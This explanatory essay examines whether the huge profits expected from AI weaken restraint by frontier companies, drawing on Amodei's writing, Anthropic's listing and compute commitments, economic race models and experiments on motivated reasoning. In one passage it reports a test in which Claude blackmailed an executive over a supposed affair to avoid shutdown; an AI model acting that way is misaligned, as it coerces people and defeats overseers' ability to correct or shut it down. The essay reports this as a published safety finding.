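# The "glittering prize" problem: how the profits expected from AI bear on restraint

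## The claim and the sums behind it

The "glittering prize" problem is the idea that AI promises so much money and power that people cannot bring themselves, or each other, to hold it back. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models. A company exercises restraint when it delays a system, limits what it does, tests it for longer or abandons it, and loses something by doing so. Amodei claims that restraint becomes very hard when trillions of dollars are at stake. A stronger claim, which grew out of his, is that leaders who stand to gain that much will ignore or play down warning signs, meaning test results or incidents that point to serious harm.

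### What Amodei wrote

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described five groups of risk, from AI systems that act against their makers to mass unemployment. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company holds off, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies holds off, authoritarian states will carry on. But he thought democracies could gain a lead of a few years by refusing to sell advanced chips and chip-making machines to their authoritarian rivals, above all China. They could use that time to build AI more carefully, under common rules for their own companies.

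Anthropic had pushed for both the export controls and the rules, and by Amodei's account US policymakers had largely rejected them. The "glittering prize" sentence is his explanation. He argues that with "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made, even the simplest measures are hard to get adopted, and he calls this "the trap". The passage is about politics, and he does not discuss there whether company heads read their own test results honestly.

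Amodei also overstates the point. He says it is very hard to impose "any restraints" on AI at all, yet the same essay records that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws that make large AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, both passed with Anthropic's support. Disclosure is about the cheapest restraint, so perhaps the difficulty applies only to measures that cost real money. He also did not hold for long to his view that slowing AI was "untenable". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a second essay, from September, in which he urged the whole industry to slow down and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He calls this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities on purpose so that safety work can keep up.

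The stronger claim, about leaders, appeared the same week as the January essay, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The column, based on an advance copy of the essay, labelled the trap passage "Seduce the powerful to silence" and took it to mean that AI leaders would be tempted to downplay risk and hide red flags. Its example was a test in which Claude blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid a shutdown. This is an odd example of hiding red flags, because Anthropic had published the result itself, and Amodei says the company publicised it more loudly than usual because it was worrying.

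He comes closer to the Axios reading in the middle of the essay, where he discusses companies under pressure, but he doesn't predict concealment. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each model, a report on its tests that often runs to hundreds of pages. Not every rival publishes such a report, and he says Anthropic could have spent that effort on commercial advantage. He expects growing competition to make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks" (the danger that AI systems act against human wishes), and he concludes that only legislation can solve this.

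One of Amodei's examples is the classifiers that Anthropic has run on its models since mid-2025 to detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. On some models they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running the model for users. A company that switched its classifiers off would save that money, while the harm from any attack would fall mostly on strangers. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping the classifiers whatever its rivals do, although all of them would be better off if everyone kept them. So far Anthropic has kept paying for its classifiers, and he credits some other companies with doing the same. This suggests that companies will bear a cost of 5 per cent, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a delay that costs half a year's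 sales.

### Four routes from money to less caution

Money could weaken restraint by at least four routes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

Axios had in mind the effect of expected profits on a leader's judgement. Someone who will become far richer if a product launches may ask for more proof that it is dangerous than that it is safe, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A leader can reason this way without deliberately concealing anything.

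A company's need for funds can do similar damage even when its chief executive sees the danger clearly. Frontier companies order chips and data centres long before customers have paid for them, so they have to keep investors and lenders confident. A long delay might frighten both.

Rivalry between companies also makes restraint harder, because a company that waits loses part of the gain to the others. This is true even for a leader who is honest, clear-sighted and rich in cash. Amodei's worry about classifiers is an example of this problem.

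The trap Amodei describes works through influence on government. Companies that expect to profit can fight rules that would bind all of them at once, and a government that relies on their growth has its own reasons to listen. Amodei writes that spending on data centres already makes up a substantial part of US economic growth, and that this ties the government's politics to the technology companies' finances. He sees the result in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's support for what he calls "extreme anti-regulatory policies".

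The distinction matters when choosing remedies. A law that bound every company equally would remove much of the pressure from rivalry but wouldn't change a leader's bias. Paying the chief executive a flat salary might reduce that bias, but the company would still need money to pay for chips.

Three other views compete with this account. The first is that markets reward safety, because customers and investors avoid products that fail. The second is that rivalry between states, chiefly the US and China, would set the pace even if nobody made a profit. The third is that the warnings serve those who give them, by advertising how powerful their products are or by inviting rules that burden smaller competitors. Amodei's essay bears on all three. He reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it was openly disagreeing with government policy, which fits the first view.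 On state rivalry, he names military value alongside economic value as a reason why authoritarian states would never stop. On the burden to smaller competitors, he points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The $3 trillion sum

Amodei gets to his trillions in a footnote. He takes the total value of labour at $60 trillion a year. That must be a figure for the whole world, since elsewhere in the essay he treats $600 billion as about 2 per cent of US output, which would make US output $30 trillion. He then supposes that an AI company supplies labour at 20 per cent of what humans cost and wins 25 per cent of the market:

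$60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20 = $3 trillion a year

On these assumptions, AI takes over work for which employers now pay $15 trillion, and its sellers charge $3 trillion for it. Employers keep the other $12 trillion, four times what the sellers take in, so a government that delays AI would disappoint many people besides the shareholders of a few companies. The workers who used to earn the $15 trillion would lose income unless they found other work, so they would have reason to favor a delay.

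The price is the least certain of the inputs. If competition between AI companies drove it down to 5 per cent of the cost of human labour, the same share of the market would bring in $750 billion. Amodei, however, thinks his figure is low, because cheaper labour would almost certainly lead people to buy more of it.

The $3 trillion is revenue, before any costs, and it is unclear who would receive it. In the footnote's hypothetical, "a company" receives it, while the main text divides it among AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the businesses that build applications on AI models. Adding their revenues together counts some money twice, since an AI company's payment for chips is also the chip maker's revenue.

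Amodei goes from $3 trillion of revenue to a valuation of about $30 trillion, and to personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He doesn't explain why the valuation would be ten times revenue. It would be if, for example, the companies kept a quarter of their revenue as profit and investors paid 40 times that profit, or if they kept half and investors paid 20 times. Either combination is generous for businesses of that size. His calculation is best read as a rough illustration of how large the prize could be if AI does a good part of the world's work and a few sellers keep their pricing power.

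### What the companies earn now

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its S-1, the prospectus that the US securities regulator requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of the same period in 2025. Moran gives $33.2 billion for the nine months to the end of September, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. That leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Amodei's $3 trillion is about 44 times that rate.

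OpenAI publishes less. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had informed investors of annualised revenue of $50 billion, with $70 billion projected by the end of the year. The company was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money. OpenAI declined to comment, so these figures are less reliable than audited ones. If they are accurate, the two companies together earn about 4 per cent of the $3 trillion.

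Headlines about Anthropic's prospectus focused on a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months, very little of which was money spent. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so they become more valuable when the company does, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. About nine-tenths of the loss therefore reflects gains to Anthropic's backers. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million. Between April and June, Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion.

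Anthropic also had plenty of cash. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that it held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

How an AI company divides its computing spending affects what a pause would cost it. By the calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the half-year. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A company in that position could stop training new models for some months, keep selling the old ones, and save money. But it would have to worry about losing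 customers to rivals and about the machines it had already ordered.

### Spending already promised

The hope of profit and commitments to spend both give a company reasons not to delay a product. Delay postpones the profit or loses it to a rival. If the company has also signed contracts for the computing power to run the product, it must pay on the agreed dates even if it has nothing to sell.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September on a confidential draft of the prospectus, describes Anthropic's plans to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80 per cent of that, or $413.7 billion, is either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases related to the chip designer Broadcom. "If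 our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company told investors, and similar terms apply at Amazon. The large exception was a deal worth up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel at 90 days' notice. In Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), one venture investor says that the suppliers "capture the most certain returns".

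Some of the financing becomes more expensive if sales are slow. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, reports a March 2026 deal that lets Anthropic pay part of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes at 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. The extra interest alone would come to about $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. These terms would apply even if Anthropic missed the conditions because of a safety delay.

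Press reports give very different totals for these promises. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the overall figure in its October filing, so newspapers did their own sums. Some counted only payments that Anthropic cannot avoid, and others added capacity that it may never take up. The deals were also growing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) already puts the ceiling on the Musk agreements, now in the name of xAI's parent SpaceX, at $120.5 billion.

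| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum payments up to June 2030 | IBTimes UK |
| At least $518 billion | Six partners over a decade, from the September draft | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate, including spending that may not happen | IBTimes UK |
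| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total through 2045, from the updated prospectus | UA.News |

The yearly bill matters more than the long-term totals for judging the pressure on a decision next year. Tom's Hardware, which puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion, estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment is in place. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The company has to keep growing fast to pay for what it has ordered, unless it uses the exits in its contracts or raises more money. Anthropic chose these terms, and told investors that computing power would be the main limit on the industry. But if its board wants to wait a year for better safety tests, that decision is now much more expensive than it would have been before the contracts.

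### The listing and who holds the shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first company devoted to frontier AI to do so. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The banks managing the sale later used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026).

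The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the company at that closing price at $1.27 trillion, counting only existing shares, or $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", which adds the shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Reports of a $2 trillion company use the diluted count and the opening price. The shares had fallen below $83 by the fourth day but were back up to $110.76 by 1 December, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, an automated market report, lists them at about $121 on 3 December. On the diluted count, that is roughly $2.2 trillion.

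At that price, investors are paying about 32 times annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, whereas Amodei assumed ten. Most of the value therefore depends on future growth. MarketBeat cites an analysis that found the price makes sense only if revenue reaches about $1 trillion within a decade, a third of Amodei's $3 trillion for a single company. A stock market listing makes hopes of this kind part of the wealth people already own. Announcing a delay can then reduce their savings that same day, whereas before the listing they would have lost only a possible future gain.

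Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on 30 November. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* includes in that day's news Amodei's statement that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Investors evidently did not panic over the delay, but nobody can isolate their reaction to it, because the report also lists a high estimate of the company's revenue and its inclusion in a major share index.

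The seven co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also control 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, although a separate trust can choose most of the board. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts each founder's fortune at more than $20 billion and notes their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their holdings. If they honour that pledge, each will still have more than $4 billion. Even if Anthropic alone reached Amodei's $30 trillion and the founders still owned 10 per cent, they would have about $430 billion each, so fortunes "well into the trillions" would require far more concentrated ownership. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the listing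 also made thousands of employees millionaires.

Outside investors hold much of the rest. GIC (2026), an investment fund owned by the government of Singapore, helped lead the May 2026 funding round alongside the fund manager Capital Group and several technology investors. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which manage ordinary people's savings, also took part. Amazon invested $5 billion in April, with up to $20 billion more to follow (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were the buyers in a $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing. Several of these companies also sell Anthropic its computing power, so they gain from its expansion as both suppliers and owners. All the shareholders, from the founders to someone with a pension fund, have limited liability, so they can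 lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company's products do to others.

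## What economic models say about large prizes and caution

### Costs that fall on other people

Limited liability gives the owners of an AI company a reason to accept more risk than the public would choose. But people may also take too much risk when a disaster would kill everyone, including them. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace explains how this could happen even among people who badly want humanity to survive.

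In one of her examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and doesn't want this to happen. But one more customer hardly changes the outcome, so the client hires the AI lawyer and saves $9,900.

Her other example is closer to the decisions of a frontier AI company. Someone must deploy the largest model yet or cancel the project. They think the model has a 1 per cent chance of threatening humanity's existence, and cancelling would badly damage their career. Suppose they value humanity's future at ten times their career. The 1 per cent risk is then as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career, which is less than the damage from cancelling, so they deploy. If cancelling would end their career, they would cancel only if they valued humanity's future at more than 100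 times their career. The interests of eight billion other people count only as far as this person cares about them, so most of the risk is an externality.

In this argument a bigger prize does lead to bigger risks, because the person's own stake in humanity's survival stays the same while the reward grows. Grace adds that people who expect others to build the dangerous system anyway see even less reason to refuse. Some say so openly, including Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that it is "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

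### Racing to the Precipice

Grace's argument works without any rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what rivals add.

In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams value a rival's success as much as their own, and when *e* is 1, they consider it as bad as a disaster.

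Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that all teams have chosen the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability *s* and cost the team *e*. The cut therefore gains it ε*se*/µ. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the cut also costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

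*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution. The table below shows the formulas' results at µ = 1 for this case and for two others, in which teams know more about each other.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
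| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk in every case, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams doesn't raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the idea that weak teams take such risks. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

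Teams in this model are less cautious when they know their position, because they can see when cutting corners would benefit them. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so it may not hold for companies that watch each other for years.

The size of the prize does not appear in these formulas, because Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1. It can still affect the risk through enmity. Suppose that losing the race leaves a team where it started, while a disaster takes away something of fixed value, such as its members' lives. Enmity is then the prize divided by the sum of the prize and that loss. If the prize equals the loss, enmity is 0.5 and two ignorant teams face no risk of disaster. If the prize is nine times as large as the loss, enmity is 0.9 and the risk is 44 per cent. Sharing the prize with the losers would reduce enmity. We can therefore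 infer little about the danger from the fact that AI might earn $3 trillion a year unless we also know what the losers would get.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation, using invented numbers, separates the size of the prize from the cost of waiting. A firm that hurries earns 10, but has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the earnings. If it waits, it earns 8 because rivals take some of its customers, but the chance of an accident falls to 5 per cent. On average, hurrying brings 10 × 0.90 = 9.0 and waiting brings 8 × 0.95 = 7.6, so the firm hurries.

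A government could try to make the firm wait by imposing a penalty for accidents. By waiting, the firm gives up 1.4 and lowers its chance of paying the penalty by five percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 1.4 ÷ 0.05 = 28. But the whole business was worth only 10 before the accident destroyed it, so the firm could not pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. Someone who cannot pay for the harm they might do treats their own assets as the most they can lose, and takes too little care. Liability law is therefore a weaker remedy when the possible harm exceeds the company's value.

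If the prize is ten times larger, the firm compares 90 with 76, and the penalty must exceed 280. A fine fixed by law at 30, which would have been enough for the smaller prize if the firm could pay it, would now have no effect. A fine set as a share of revenue would grow with the prize, although the firm would be no better able to pay it.

If waiting instead reduces the prize only from 10 to 9.95, hurrying is worth 9.0 and waiting is worth 9.95 × 0.95, or about 9.45, so the firm waits. With a prize ten times as large, the values are 90 and about 94.5, and the firm still waits. With these accident risks, it hurries only if waiting would reduce the prize by more than about 5.3 per cent, however large the prize is.

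The size of the prize makes no difference here because the firm would lose only the prize in an accident, so the gain and the loss grow together. Size matters when an accident also brings a loss that doesn't grow with the prize, such as a fixed fine or the death of Grace's project leader. Whether trillions of dollars would overwhelm caution therefore depends on what share of them a delay would lose and what else the decision-maker stands to lose.

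### When a valuable business makes its owner careful

A theory from banking implies the opposite. A bank that fails loses its licence, or charter, so an owner with a valuable charter has more reason to be careful. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley published a study of large American banks, whose charters had long protected them from competition. Banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. Keeley argued that as competition increased, charters lost value and banks took more risk.

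To apply the same reasoning to the worked example, suppose that the firm already owns a business worth *F*, which an accident would also destroy. The firm will wait if 0.95 × (8 + *F*) is greater than 0.90 × (10 + *F*), which is true when *F* is more than 28. This is the same figure as the penalty, because in both cases an accident costs the firm an extra 28. But the firm would lose the business even if it were too poor to pay a penalty.

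By this logic, Anthropic's valuation of more than $1 trillion should make it cautious, because a serious accident could wipe out much of that sum. However, most of the valuation rests on future growth. Unlike Keeley's banks, which could keep their charters without doing anything new, a frontier AI company would probably lose its lead if it stopped advancing. If a delay would let a rival capture the expected growth, the high valuation is also a reason to hurry. A valuable franchise gives a company no added reason to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders but leave the company intact.

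### Race models from 2025 and 2026

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each change their speed of development at any time, from zero up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which a rival's capability reduces it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two equally capable firms cannot sustain a safe pace together. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a strategy of pacing is a stable outcome and racing at every stage stops being one. Between these limits, each firm's best choice depends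 on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in this range, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that never slows earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing. Two equally capable firms that expected each other to slow would both be better off pacing.

Multiplying both firms' profits by ten would not change these limits. Firms have more reason to race when profit rises steeply with each gain in capability. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a breach by speeding up, so quick detection deters breaches. That setup seems closer to the position of companies that release several AI models a year.

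Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that making a catastrophe worse does not deter rivals from deploying a system that might cause it. In his model, two rivals compete for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a catastrophe would ruin both, whichever of them caused it. Tan assumes that if one waits, the other will go ahead and the danger will be the same. The harm from a catastrophe then counts equally against waiting and deploying, so it cancels out. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rivals deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it on average. He predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race either.

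Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. He says the results differ because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. Tan reaches a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh because he assumes that a company's own caution does not make disaster less likely. In their model, caution does reduce the risk, because a leader that pauses holds back the most dangerous system in existence. Tan's assumption is more plausible for a company in fourth place, whose pause would change little, than for the leader.

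Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race among three companies. Each divides its computing power among research, safety and customers. More research brings the company sooner to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but leaves it less time to learn how to make such a system safe. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle:

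hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the industry would own at the end. The companies keep the rest whoever wins. *Nr* is larger than *r* because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds.

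In Gan's main scenario, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest for the prize. The three companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule bound all three, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent a month and they would finish in 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. If only one company slowed to the pace it would keep under that rule, the chance would still be 57 per cent. This supports Amodei's argument that one company can do little by holding off alone.

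As in the worked example, the prize's effect depends on its share of everything at stake, so the hurdle would be the same if everything were ten times as valuable. If the prize's share fell from a half to a quarter, the companies would cut research from 50 per cent of their computing power to about 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 per cent.

None of these figures is a forecast. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would devote half of their computing power to research. The large role of the contest therefore follows partly from these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it, compared with 65 per cent in the main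 scenario. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers. That may exaggerate the hurry, since a company that can keep selling its current models has less to fear from a delay.

Firms in these models usually act more hastily when they have more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, and that without one, firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Which happens depends on how much a firm loses by deploying later than its rivals.

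### How much risk a large prize can justify

Whether a firm should hurry also depends on the harm to others. Suppose each accident in the worked example costs strangers 40. Waiting then saves them 2 on average and costs the firm 1.4, so society gains if the firm waits. If the prize grows tenfold and the harm stays at 40, waiting costs the firm 14 and still saves strangers only 2, so the firm is right to hurry. If the harm also grows tenfold, waiting saves strangers 20, which is again more than the firm loses.

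Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that receives all of AI's benefits and bears all of its risk, so there is no externality. In his model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of human extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI therefore brings 10 per cent more consumption in every later year, against an expected loss equivalent to 6 per cent, and people should continue using it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop when it is worth ten times as much.

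How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious assumption, a risk aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not start at all under either assumption. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", so the contrast between these answers matters more than the exact figures.

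Under the cautious assumption, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount to wellbeing, so a far larger prize justifies little extra risk. Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives, because people don't tire of extra years as they do of extra consumption. He also notes that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich. By the same reasoning, a founder who already has $20 billion should be far more cautious than most people. Founders who aren't either want something that money doesn't measure well, such as influence or victory, or misjudge the danger.

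Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model many industries that can adopt a new technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. In the model, the best course is to adopt it slowly at first. Private firms move too fast because they take the productivity gains and leave part of the damage to others (an externality). If the damage is proportional to those gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, since there is more to lose by adopting it before understanding it. They also find that a single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough.

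### Beliefs that the sums take for granted

The race models describe people who know the odds and act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, including those who build it, see "a grain of truth" in the explanation from incentives but think it explains less than many people suppose. They give more weight to a culture that has grown used to extreme risks, to misplaced optimism, and to leaders who discuss extinction without quite believing in it. This is their interpretation of what other people think, based partly on knowing some of them, and it is hard to test.

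The mathematician Olle Häggström suggests four motives in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). The models address two of them, market pressure and the belief that someone else will build the system anyway. Another is the conviction that one's own company must build it first, which he traces through the industry's history. OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Armstrong and colleagues would call this enmity, and it could drive a race even with no money at stake.

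Häggström's remaining motive, a "we can handle it" culture, changes the odds that people use in the calculation. In the worked example, a firm accepts a cost of 0.05 to wait because it knows that hurrying doubles the risk. If its leaders come to believe, through motivated reasoning or overconfidence, that hurrying is just as safe, they will value hurrying at 9.50 and waiting at 9.45, and so choose to hurry.

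## What experiments show about money and judgement

A leader who tells the public that a risky product is safe may be lying, or may believe it. The difference matters because the threat of punishment can deter a liar but does little to change a sincere person's mind. Experimenters can often tell lying from sincere belief by paying people for accuracy. Someone who knowingly exaggerates in public should give a more accurate answer in private when accuracy earns them money. If the private answer is just as slanted, they probably believe it.

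### Learning your side before you read the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file from a road accident case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. If they couldn't agree on a settlement, they paid court costs and had to accept the award of a real judge who had read the file. Before bargaining, each student guessed that award, with a small bonus for a close guess. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed higher than those playing the driver, even though both had read the same file.

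The experimenters also varied when the students learned their roles. Among pairs who knew their sides before they read the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, so much of the bias must have formed while they were reading. In a follow-up by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998), bargainers settled more often if they first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. A company could easily do something similar by asking the people who want to launch a product to write the case against launching it.

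"Bribing the Self", by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen, tested whether advice depends on when advisers learn of a commission. Advisers earned the commission if they recommended a particular product to a client. Those who learned of it before judging the products gave more biased advice than those who learned of it afterwards. Both groups could earn the same commission when they gave their advice, so greed alone should have affected them equally. The likely explanation is that advisers who knew early could persuade themselves that the product with the commission was better, while the others had already formed an opinion and would have had to go against it knowingly.

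In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Saccardo suggests that firms could reduce this self-deception by telling advisers about commissions later and leaving them less room for judgement. The founder of an AI company knows about their shares long before any test result arrives, so delaying the information isn't possible. Having someone without shares read the results first might help.

### Auditors and hired agents

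Auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose accounts they check pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors five cases in which accounting rules offered no clear answer. The auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had reason to be strict. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the others. Their own valuations also favoured the company, but that difference could have been due to chance.

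This experiment did not reward accuracy, so it can't show whether the auditors believed their answers. To find out, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, most of them in their twenties, through newspapers and university campuses. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a fictional company. After giving public advice, the agents told the experimenter privately what they thought the company was worth. A panel of professors had valued it at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure.

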